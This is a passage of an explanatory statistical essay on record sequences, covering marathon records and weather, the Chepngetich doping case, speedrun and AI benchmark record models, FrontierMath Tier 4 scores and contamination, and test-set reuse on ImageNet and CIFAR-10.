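Drift explains part of this, but not why the fast times came in the same race. Suppose the sport has improved so much that any fast marathon has a 10% chance of producing a world record. If the ten starters are equally good and run independently, each has about a 1% chance of beating the old record, and three or more do so in only 1 race in 7,600. If only three outstanding runners can beat it, and their chances are equal, all three do so in about 1 race in 24,000.

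Now suppose that only one race day in five is fast enough for records, and that on a fast day the field has a 50% chance of producing one. The overall chance of a record is still 10% per race, but each runner's chance on a fast day is nearly 7%. Three or more runners then beat the old record in about 1 of every 200 races, fast or slow. Shared fast conditions therefore make the London result nearly 40 times more likely.

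### What the runners shared

The weather affected all the runners. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported temperatures in the mid-teens and light winds, close to ideal for fast running. Sawe had hoped to attempt the record in Berlin in 2025, but the weather there was unsuitable.

The leading runners also shared a pace. The men who took the first six places passed 5 km together in 14:14, a pace equivalent to a 2:00:03 marathon, and were still together at halfway in 1:00:29. The group began to break up only as it approached 30 km. Sawe and Kejelcha then ran the next two 5 km sections in 13:54 and 13:42. If the group had started more slowly, all six would probably have finished more slowly.

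Weather makes runners' results similar through a common cause, but rivals influence each other directly. Sawe did not pull away from Kejelcha until the last mile, and in World Athletics' *In his words* (2026) he recalled that seeing Kejelcha gave him "that morale to keep pushing". Without Kejelcha, Sawe might have run a slower time.

The women's race on the same day showed a similar pattern. Tigst Assefa of Ethiopia beat her own record for races without men by nine seconds. The next two women ran with Assefa for much of the second half and missed the old record by three and five seconds.

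*A physiological perspective on the first official sub 2 hour* (2026) cites a framework in which an official time under two hours requires technology, nutrition, environment and the runner's physiology to all be right at the same time. Shoes and nutrition are shared across more races than weather is. New shoes are available in many races over several seasons, so they appear mainly as drift in a long sequence of times. Good weather lasts for a day and appears as a cluster of fast times in one race.

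The conditions in London helped only the runners in that race, whereas luck shared by every attempt would leave the record rate at 1/n. Exchangeability fails because swapping a London time with one from a hot race elsewhere would separate times that were run in the same conditions.

Part of the model still holds if each race, rather than each runner, counts as an attempt. Suppose 100 earlier races had ten elite men each, and whole races are exchangeable. By the 1/n rule, the latest race has a 1/101 chance of producing a record, the same as the 10/1010 calculated from individual runners. Dependence within a race therefore does not change the chance of a record, only how many runners beat the old mark when there is one. The model must still allow for drift from one race to the next.

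### How surprising was 2:09:56?

On 13 October 2024, Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya won the Chicago Marathon in 2:09:56. She was the first woman to run a marathon in under 2:10, and she beat the world record by nearly two minutes and her own best by nearly five. Some commentators suspected doping, while others credited better shoes and having men to run behind. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) asked how probable such a time was, given earlier results from Chicago.

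Unlike Angus, they did not rely on records alone. Their main analysis used the ten fastest women of each year from 1998 to 2023, without 2020, when there was no race. They left out 2024 so that the result in question could not influence the prediction. To model the fastest time Y in a race, they used the generalized extreme value distribution, which approximates the best of a large number of independent draws:

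P(Y ≤ y) = 1 − exp{−[1 + ξ(μ − y)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets roughly where winning times lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how far the fast tail extends. When ξ is zero, this is the Gumbel distribution, reversed here because lower times are better. When ξ is negative, there is a fastest possible time, μ + σ/ξ. With a related formula for the joint distribution of the ten fastest times, the same three parameters can be estimated from all ten times instead of only the winner's. Mabe and Smith's estimates of ξ were between −0.5 and −0.6 or slightly lower, so the tail is short and large jumps in the record should be rare.

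They tried three assumptions about μ: that it stayed constant, that it changed by the same amount each year, and that this yearly amount changed after 2016, the last year before Nike introduced its Vaporfly shoes.

| Trend in μ | Estimated change | Best-fitting limit for 2024 | Chance of a winning time under 2:10 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2:13:09 | not calculated |
| Linear | 13 seconds faster each year | 2:12:33 | 0.011 |
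| New slope after 2016 | 97 seconds faster each year since 2016 | 2:07:15 | 0.25 |

The linear trend fits far better than no trend, and the model with a change of slope fits better still, with a p-value of about 0.00006 against the linear model. Before 2016 there was no clear trend in either direction.

The best-fitting linear model puts the limit at 2:12:33, which is slower than the old world record of 2:11:53, so under this version of the model any world record in Chicago would have been impossible. But the data do not determine the parameters exactly, so Mabe and Smith drew thousands of plausible combinations and simulated winning times from each. About 1.1% of the simulated times were under 2:10, which is where the 0.011 comes from, and all of them came from combinations with a faster limit than the best fit.

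Mabe and Smith also calculated a 0.347 chance of a time under 2:10, given that the winner broke the world record. Together, the two figures imply that the linear model gave about a 3% chance of a world record of any size in that race. As with Sawe's run, most of the surprise was that the record was broken at all. Smith had done the same conditional calculation, without a trend, for the 3,000 metres record that Wang Junxia of China set in 1993, and obtained 0.00047, which makes Wang's record far more surprising by this measure.

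Chepngetich's time seems almost ordinary under the model with a change of slope, but there are reasons to doubt the probability of 0.25. Under this model, some plausible values for the fastest possible women's time are close to the men's world record, which few people in the sport would believe. The data also fit a change after 2010 better than one after 2016. A change in 2010 is too early for the shoes to be the cause, and Mabe and Smith suggest larger financial rewards and the move away from women-only races as other possible causes. With this earlier change, the probability is between 0.029 and 0.066, depending on how many runners they included from each year.

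Mabe and Smith also varied the starting year and the prior assumptions about the parameters. Across all their variations, the probability ranged from 0.004 to 0.063 with a linear trend and from 0.028 to 0.392 with a change of slope. The highest value is almost a hundred times the lowest, and much of the difference comes from the choice of trend. They concluded that even the lowest values were too large to cast serious doubt on the record. This is reasonable, especially since Chicago is only one of several races each year in which a woman might have run such a time.

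Their calculation has the same weakness the London race exposed. The formula for the ten fastest times treats runners in the same year as independent apart from the trend, although they run in the same weather. In 2007 the heat was so extreme that police stopped the race, and all the leading times were slow. Leaving out 2007 made little difference to the results. But smaller variations in weather affect every other year too, so ten times from one race contain less information than ten independent times would. The model therefore probably understates the uncertainty in the trend and the limit.

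### The doping ban

On 14 March 2025, five months after the Chicago race, Chepngetich gave a sample that tested positive for hydrochlorothiazide, a banned diuretic that can mask other drugs. The Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles doping cases for the sport, provisionally suspended her in July and announced a three-year ban on 23 October, after she admitted the violations (*Howman*, 2025). The BBC's *Marathon record holder Chepngetich given three-year ban* reported that her results from before the March sample would stand, including the world record, and that the unit would continue to investigate evidence from her phone.

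No ruling has established a violation in the Chicago race. The record still stood almost a year after the ban. World Athletics' *Assefa holds on for 2:11:04 as Adola regains Berlin crown* (2026) reports that Assefa was chasing 2:09:56 in September 2026.

The ban does not show that Mabe and Smith miscalculated. They had written that an analysis like theirs could never prove or disprove doping. A model fitted to results can estimate how surprising a time is, but not whether the runner achieved it fairly. Judging that would also require knowing how common doping is and how much faster it makes runners, which cannot be learned from finishing times alone. Similarly, a benchmark score alone cannot show whether the test items were in a model's training data.

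Mabe and Smith fitted their model to the times that runners actually achieved, whether or not all of them were clean, so a low probability from the model is not the probability that a clean runner would achieve such a time. If doping had been common among the fastest women in earlier years, the fitted trend and limit would already reflect it, and another doped performance would have looked normal. The earlier results also included two of Chepngetich's own wins in Chicago.

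When doping authorities decide which results to cancel, the date of a sample can matter more than the finishing time. Peres Jepchirchir of Kenya, the reigning world champion, won the 2026 Sydney Marathon without setting a world record. Nazare (2026), in *Athletics-World marathon champion Jepchirchir provisionally banned by AIU over EPO finding*, reported that she had tested positive for the blood booster EPO in a sample taken before the race. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), she admitted using it, received a three-year ban in November and lost the title to the runner-up, Irene Cheptai, subject to a 30-day appeal period.

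## Speedruns and AI benchmarks: the model tested on record sequences

The marathon forecasts depended on a short list of records, so two new entries could move a predicted date by decades. Speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, offers much longer lists. Players agree on rules for each category of run, and speedrun.com keeps the leaderboards. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected every category with at least 50 world records among the site's 100 most popular games, which gave them 1,731 records in 25 categories, or about 69 per category. They also collected 1,552 improvements to the best score on 435 machine-learning benchmarks.

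### How quickly improvements shrink

Erdil and Sevilla first modelled how much each record improves on the one before. If Rₜ is the tth record time in a category, their equation is

log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

For small improvements, log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) is almost equal to the fraction by which the time falls, so a typical improvement follows a power law, proportional to tᵝ. The coefficient α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is a normally distributed error. This is a random effects model, which treats each category's α and β as draws from distributions that all categories share. The estimates for a category with few records can therefore use information from the others.

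The model, fitted to the first 50 records in each category, gives an average α of −2.48 and an average β of −0.93. In a typical category, the second record is about 8% faster than the first, the eleventh about 1% faster than the tenth, and the fiftieth about 0.2% faster than the forty-ninth.

To test the model's forecasts, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to only the first ten records in each speedrun category and predicted the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The benchmark sequences were much shorter, so they held back only the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted that. They took the benchmark data, error rates between 0% and 100%, from the website Papers with Code in November 2021. They measured improvements in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the share of correct answers.

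In the table below, the L² error gives extra weight to large misses, while the L¹ error is the average size of a miss.

| Forecast of the next improvement | Speedruns, L² | Speedruns, L¹ | Benchmarks, L² | Benchmarks, L¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.33% | 0.77% | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Random effects, power law | 3.20% | 0.59% | 16.9% | 10.6% |
| Random effects, exponential decay | – | – | 17.3% | 10.8% |
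| Separate power law for each category | 3.22% | 0.62% | – | – |
| Moving average of past improvements | 3.32% | 0.68% | – | – |

The L² error for speedruns hardly falls because most of it comes from a few very large improvements that every method missed. The L¹ error falls by almost a quarter. However, a forecast of "no improvement" is easy to beat here because every case in the test is a new record, which makes that forecast always too low.

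A forecast for a fixed date is a fairer test, because the record may not have changed by then. Erdil and Sevilla combined a power law for the size of improvements with a simple regression for the time between them, and predicted the record eight weeks ahead. Their L² error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change.

On the benchmarks, improvements shrank more slowly, with an average β of −0.57. The sequences were too short to tell whether a power law or exponential decay fits better.

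### Gaps that should grow

The sizes of the improvements depend on the distribution, so almost any pattern of sizes is compatible with independent draws from some distribution. Timing is a stricter test. Under the independent-draws model, the number of attempts made so far grows by a factor of about e from one record to the next. If players make attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records should grow by about the same factor. For example, if one record lasts a day, the tenth record after it should typically last about 60 years.

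Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps in both datasets seemed to stay constant or grow slowly and linearly. They thought the mismatch with the model was so obvious from the plots that it needed no statistical test.

For speedruns, the number of records leads to the same conclusion. The harmonic sum reaches 50 only after about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Eight billion people each making one attempt a minute would need about 700,000 years to make that many. Erdil and Sevilla chose categories that already had at least 50 records, which favours long sequences, but this selection can't explain the surplus, because the chance of 50 or more records in a million independent attempts is below one in a trillion.

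The evidence from the benchmarks is weaker. The longest of the 435 sequences had 14 records, and the harmonic sum reaches 14 only after about 675,000 attempts, far more than researchers are likely to have made on one benchmark. But if researchers had made 1,000 independent attempts on every benchmark, about five benchmarks would have reached 14 records by luck. The average benchmark had 4.6 records, counting the first, and the model predicts that many after only 54 attempts. The counts alone therefore don't rule out independent draws. The case against the model on benchmarks depends on the gaps between records, which Erdil and Sevilla judged by eye, and on the assumption that researchers submitted results at a steady rate.

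Drift is the obvious explanation for the speedruns, but it would have to slow down as times get harder to improve. In the linear-drift model from athletics, the record rate settles at a constant, which would produce roughly constant gaps between records. But steady drift would also keep the average improvement constant, whereas improvements in speedruns shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t. The drift would have to be uneven too, since a few categories switched suddenly from slow progress to fast. A newly discovered shortcut could cause such a switch, because every player who learns it gets faster.

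### Letting the number of attempts grow

Another way to make the model fit is to keep the distribution fixed and let the number of attempts grow, as Yang did for athletes. The economists Samuel Kortum and Charles Jones both described productivity growth as draws from a distribution. As Erdil and Sevilla explain, Jones avoided the growing gaps by assuming that people combine existing recipes into new ones. N recipes give 2ᴺ combinations, each of which counts as an attempt.

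Every new recipe then doubles the number of attempts, so, as in Yang's model, it has an even chance of producing a record. Records therefore arrive steadily if new recipes do.

The model can fit speedruns only if an attempt is something other than a run. Setting 50 records takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts on average, and faster growth in attempts shortens the time this takes without reducing the number. That number is less implausible if an attempt is a combination of tricks, because 72 tricks, each either used or not, have more than 3 × 10²¹ combinations. But players cannot have tried more than a tiny fraction of these, so the model no longer describes what they do.

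Erdil and Sevilla object more generally that a modeller can match any set of record dates by choosing how the number of attempts changes over time, and any set of improvements by choosing the distribution. A model that leaves both free can fit every possible record sequence, so a good fit is no evidence for it. The objection no longer applies if the number of attempts is known independently, because the record dates then test the model.

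Many record histories omit failed attempts. In 2022 Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom developed a Bayesian model for such histories, and Erdil and Sevilla later criticised the model. If higher results are better and f and F are defined as before, each period with a record multiplies the likelihood by f at the new record. Each period without one multiplies it by F at the standing record, which is the probability that a single draw fails to beat that record. Combining this likelihood with prior assumptions gives a range of plausible distributions, and simulating further draws from them gives a forecast. The method still assumes one draw per period from an unchanging distribution, so it has the same problem with the gaps.

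Sevilla and Lindbloom used their model to forecast athletics records and assumed that results follow a Gumbel distribution. Erdil and Sevilla objected to this assumption. Their estimate of β for speedruns is close to −1. When β is −1, the improvements have the sizes that independent draws would produce if the logarithms of the times, rather than the times, followed a Gumbel distribution. They warned that this could change the earlier forecasts significantly.

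The objection matters most when records fall by a large factor. A Gumbel distribution for the times themselves allows times below zero, which is a serious flaw for a game whose record falls from an hour to a few minutes. In a mature running event, records change by only a few percent. Over that range a logarithm is almost a straight line, so the two assumptions should give similar results.

### FrontierMath's records

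FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Most of them are unpublished, so it is a useful place to look for drift without much contamination (test items or close copies in a model's training data). Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Sevilla wrote their paper, released it in November 2024. The original 300 problems had three levels of difficulty, Tiers 1–3, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them.

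In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that this was only one problem more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved, not a significant difference. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Luck therefore affects which model holds a record when the leaders are close.

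On Tiers 1–3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, and in March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50%. The scores on Tier 4 rose further:

| Model or system | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
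| Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | original | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% | 34 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | revised | 90.2% | 37 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | revised | 100% | 41 of 41 |

The co-mathematician, whose score comes from AgentWiki's *frontier math*, is a system that coordinates several AI agents rather than a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the model's score to 98%. The perfect score comes from an Epoch evaluation dated 29 September 2026, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks it first among 26 models. No strict record is possible after that, because no later score can exceed a perfect one.

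### A test that changed

The test changed during this sequence. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) from November 2025, because models were increasingly running out of them. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. After re-grading one of them, it credited five OpenAI model settings with another correct answer each.

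Conditions also differed between evaluators. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running Python code. OpenAI ran its own early evaluations on 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. Scores obtained under such different conditions are not draws from the same distribution, even if they come from the same model.

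The largest change came in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. On Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Epoch had earlier estimated from a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the flags, and by the time of Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the share had risen to 42%.

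A model that solves a faulty problem correctly usually gets no credit for it, so the original scores understated what models could do. Part of the jump from 48% to more than 80% came from repairing the test. But the repair can't explain the whole rise to Claude Fable 5's 90.2%. Even if all 23 problems the co-mathematician solved had survived the revision, and it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 35 out of 41, or 85%.

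### Counting attempts and records

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists 100 model settings that Epoch scored on the original Tiers 1–3, with release dates from June 2024 to May 2026. For 100 independent attempts, the expected number of records is the harmonic sum, 5.2. But many of the settings are the same model with more or less reasoning time, so their scores are not independent. Counting each of the 56 release dates as one attempt lowers the expected number to 4.6.

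The published Tier 4 scores imply at least eight records, even if GPT-5.6 Sol didn't set one because Claude Fable 5 came first. The number may be higher, since other models could have set records in between. Luck alone could produce eight records in 100 attempts, so the minimum count is not enough to tell whether the independent-draws model holds.

The timing is more informative. At least four of these records were set between GPT-5.4 Pro's record in March 2026 and the end of September. Under the independent-draws model, the expected number of new records is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the number of attempts grows, so an expected count of four would require attempts to grow about 55-fold in roughly six months. If the number of attempts had doubled, the chance of four or more records would be about 1 in 180. Growth of 55-fold is implausible, because GPT-5.4 Pro was the 87th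 setting on the list for Tiers 1–3 and only 13 more followed by mid-May.

Repeated runs of one model provide another check, because they are draws from one fixed distribution as long as the model and the conditions stay the same. Epoch used repeated runs of GPT-5 to estimate what share of FrontierMath problems the model would solve at least once if it had unlimited attempts. In posts that Lightnews (2025) republished, Epoch put this limit below 50%. The best single run should score lower still, because the limit counts every problem solved in any run. About five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 in a single run. GPT-5 would probably never have reached that score by luck, however many times it was run, which suggests that the newer model's score came from a better distribution.

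### What OpenAI had access to

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to much of it that other developers lacked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out the details for the original version:

| Part of the test | Private problems | Problems OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

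Epoch held out the rest. If this access explained the records set by OpenAI's models, those models should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those problems and 42% on the others, but on Tier 4 it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The Tier 4 comparison is the cleaner of the two because Epoch withheld the problems themselves, not only the solutions. But with 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, a moderate advantage could easily go undetected. The held-out problems may also happen to be easier. Comparing how other developers' models perform on the same two groups would help separate the effect of access from that of difficulty.

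Later scores are stronger evidence. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered every private Tier 4 problem correctly, including those Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. At least 13 of the 20 problems originally withheld must have survived the revision, because Epoch removed only seven problems from the whole set. Access to the other problems could not have supplied those answers directly.

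Some leakage remains possible. Developers who host their own models could in principle keep the questions that Epoch sends them. For data security, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers. A model can also find a solution in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about, which let it skip much of the intended work. This was within the rules, because Epoch allows web searches.

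The last Tier 4 problem to be solved did not follow this pattern. Its author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

The independent-draws model therefore most likely failed on FrontierMath because of drift, as the AI models improved. A run of new records on another benchmark is not in itself evidence of contamination, since improvement can produce the same pattern where little has leaked. To detect contamination, researchers have to compare scores on items that may have leaked with scores on items that cannot have leaked.

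### How far from saturation?

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer separate the leading models. Erdil and Sevilla concluded from data up to 2021 that machine-learning benchmarks were generally far from saturation, based on their estimates of β. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the record approaches a limit. Otherwise, the sum grows without bound. The estimates were close to −1 for speedruns but about −0.5 for benchmarks, which showed no sign of approaching a limit.

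The speedrun data are a reason for caution about such estimates. Fitting the model to the first ten records in each category gave an average β of −1.30, which implies a limit on how fast the game can be finished, but fitting it to the first 50 gave an average of −0.93, which implies no limit. As with Angus's marathon curve, the estimated limit depended on how many records were used, and most of the benchmark sequences had fewer than ten.

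Erdil and Sevilla expected that most benchmarks would have an error rate that no model could get below, and that progress would slow as scores approached it. They also thought sudden jumps were unlikely but possible, estimating that about one improvement in 50 would be roughly ten times the size of recent ones.

They were right that rapid progress would continue, but a benchmark that is far from saturation by their measure can still saturate quickly. By the time FrontierMath appeared, three years after their data ended, older mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguished the best models well. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 then rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

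Their regression would have suggested a much longer sequence. Going from 5% to 97.6% is a change of about 6.6 in log-odds, which would take well over 100 improvements on a benchmark with average coefficients. Tier 4 could not have had that many in either version, because each strict record requires solving at least one more problem than the last and there were never more than 48 private problems. With so few problems, any new record has to raise the score by a large step.

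FrontierMath also shows that errors in a test, rather than the limits of the models, can determine the highest achievable score. Errors in 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems capped scores at a level nobody had measured when the first records were set. A curve fitted to those records might have levelled off near that cap, and the revision of the benchmark would then have made the forecast obsolete.

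Even a perfect Tier 4 score leaves harder mathematics unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models the same 68 problems, which mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, and the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. These results include the failures, but when companies announce that AI has solved an open problem, they often do not disclose how many others it attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

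## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle: test sets reused for years

FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted less than 15 months before a model solved every private problem, but two older image-recognition benchmarks stayed in use for nearly a decade. In ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and in CIFAR-10 they sort tiny pictures into ten, such as frogs, trucks and ships. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers reporting CIFAR-10 results.

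Test-set reuse means scoring many models on the same items. It becomes adaptive when developers use earlier scores to choose or build later models. Reuse alone changes what a record score means, but not how often models set records.

### Why reuse leaves the record rate at 1/n

Suppose developers draw models independently from one fixed distribution and score them all on the same test set T. Once T is fixed, each score depends only on its own model, so the scores are independent draws from a single distribution. A different T would give a different distribution, but apart from ties, the nth score would still have a 1/n chance of being a record. The chance is therefore also 1/n when averaged over all the test sets the benchmark's makers could have drawn.

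If we don't know how hard the test T is, the scores are exchangeable but not independent. A high score from the first model is evidence that T is easy, which makes high scores from the other models more likely.

The proof requires that the models do not depend on T. It fails if developers react to earlier scores or if test items enter the training data.

### How much the best score overstates its holder

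A model's true accuracy is the share it would get right of an unlimited supply of items made the same way as the test set. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer the same 1,000 items, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about 83.2%. The record holder's score then overstates its true accuracy by about 3.2 points because it was the best of many, and this excess is the record's selection bias.

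This assumes that the models make their errors independently. In practice, models tend to fail on the same items. A model's score can then be written as

score of model i = 80 + C + Dᵢ

where C is the luck that all the models share, because the test set happens to be easy or hard, and Dᵢ is the luck of model i alone. When two scores are compared, C cancels. The winner is the model with the largest Dᵢ, whatever C is. C also averages zero over possible test sets, so it adds nothing to the expected selection bias.

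If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of Dᵢ is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. With ρ = 0.75, that factor is one half, and the selection bias falls to about 1.6 points. The shared part of the error still matters for estimating the models' true accuracy, because it moves all 100 scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The table gives the selection bias, in percentage points, for different numbers of equally good models on 1,000 items.

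| Models scored so far | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

A leaderboard of equally good models would therefore look like slow progress. If the models' errors were independent, about five records would take the best score from around 80% to around 83%. On a fresh test set of new items made in the same way as the old ones, the record holder's expected score would be 80% again.

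The example leaves out adaptive reuse and contamination, which can both increase the overstatement. It also leaves out real differences between models, which reduce the overstatement because part of the winner's lead then comes from higher true accuracy. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of two points, the selection bias for 100 models falls from 3.2 to about 1.7 points with independent errors, and from 1.6 to about 0.5 points with errors correlated at 0.75.

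### How similar real models are

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, measuring how often both models were right or both were wrong on the same image. The average pair matched on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made errors independently. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies an error correlation of about 0.6. In the example with 1,000 items, that correlation would reduce the selection bias from 3.2 to 2.0 points.

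All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of the images correctly, and all misclassified another 4.7%. Nearly a third of the test set therefore had no effect on the models' ranking.

Mania and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10 models produced by an automatic search. Twenty of these, picked at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. This is much higher agreement than among the ImageNet models, but models this accurate would agree on 93.8% of images even if their errors were independent. The implied correlation is again about 0.6.

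The size of the test set matters even more than similarity between the models. ImageNet's original test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error at average accuracy is only 0.19 points. (Researchers call it the validation set, but most papers use it as the test set.) The top score among a million equally accurate models with independent errors would overstate that model's true accuracy by about 0.9 points. Mania and colleagues calculated a stricter guarantee, that with 95% probability the scores of 257,397 models would all be within one point of their true accuracies. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. But both calculations assume that nobody used the test set to choose the models.

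### New images for old benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of adaptive reuse had made the scores misleading. The researchers built new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students did the labelling that paid students had done before. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then scored existing models on the new images.

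Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
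| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best model on the original ImageNet images came only third on the new ones, but this is weak evidence that luck had put it first. If its errors and NASNet's correlate at 0.6, the difference between their scores on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Its original lead over NASNet was also 0.4 points, so a real lead of that size could easily disappear on the new test set.

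Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation to the old test set was an unlikely cause of the fall in accuracy. They reasoned that later models had had more opportunity to adapt, so adaptation should have made improvements smaller on the new images than on the old ones. The improvements were larger, with each additional point on the original test set corresponding to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images.

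Scores near 100% have little room to differ, and harder images spread them out, so the 1.69 should not be read as a sign that later models had become more robust. Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model in which each network has a skill and each image a difficulty, both measured on the scale of a normal distribution. The seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table had original accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4%, but when accuracies are converted to that scale, they all fell by nearly the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations. Equally harder images would lower every model's score in this way, with no extra penalty or bonus for the later ones.

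The comparison can detect overfitting that grew over time but not overfitting that affected all models equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledged. Ruling out the second kind would take a test set drawn from exactly the same source as the original, ideally one that the makers had set aside at the start.

### Why the scores fell

Chance in drawing the new images cannot explain a fall of 11 points, since it accounts for only about one point either way on 10,000 images. The main suspect is how people chose the images. Each online worker saw a grid of candidate photographs and picked those that showed a given category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same candidates, all with correct labels:

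| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the first version, which gave the headline results, should have been about as easy as the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found one reason it was harder. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr candidates were mostly poorer matches to their categories than the images in ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered. When a candidate and an ImageNet image had the same high measured frequency, the candidate's was therefore more likely to be too high by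 chance.

They compare this to flipping coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, those coins look two-headed. Flipping them again shows that they are ordinary. Selection biases a record in the same way, except that the lucky choice is a model instead of an image.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall. Overfitting could have caused some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets of images.

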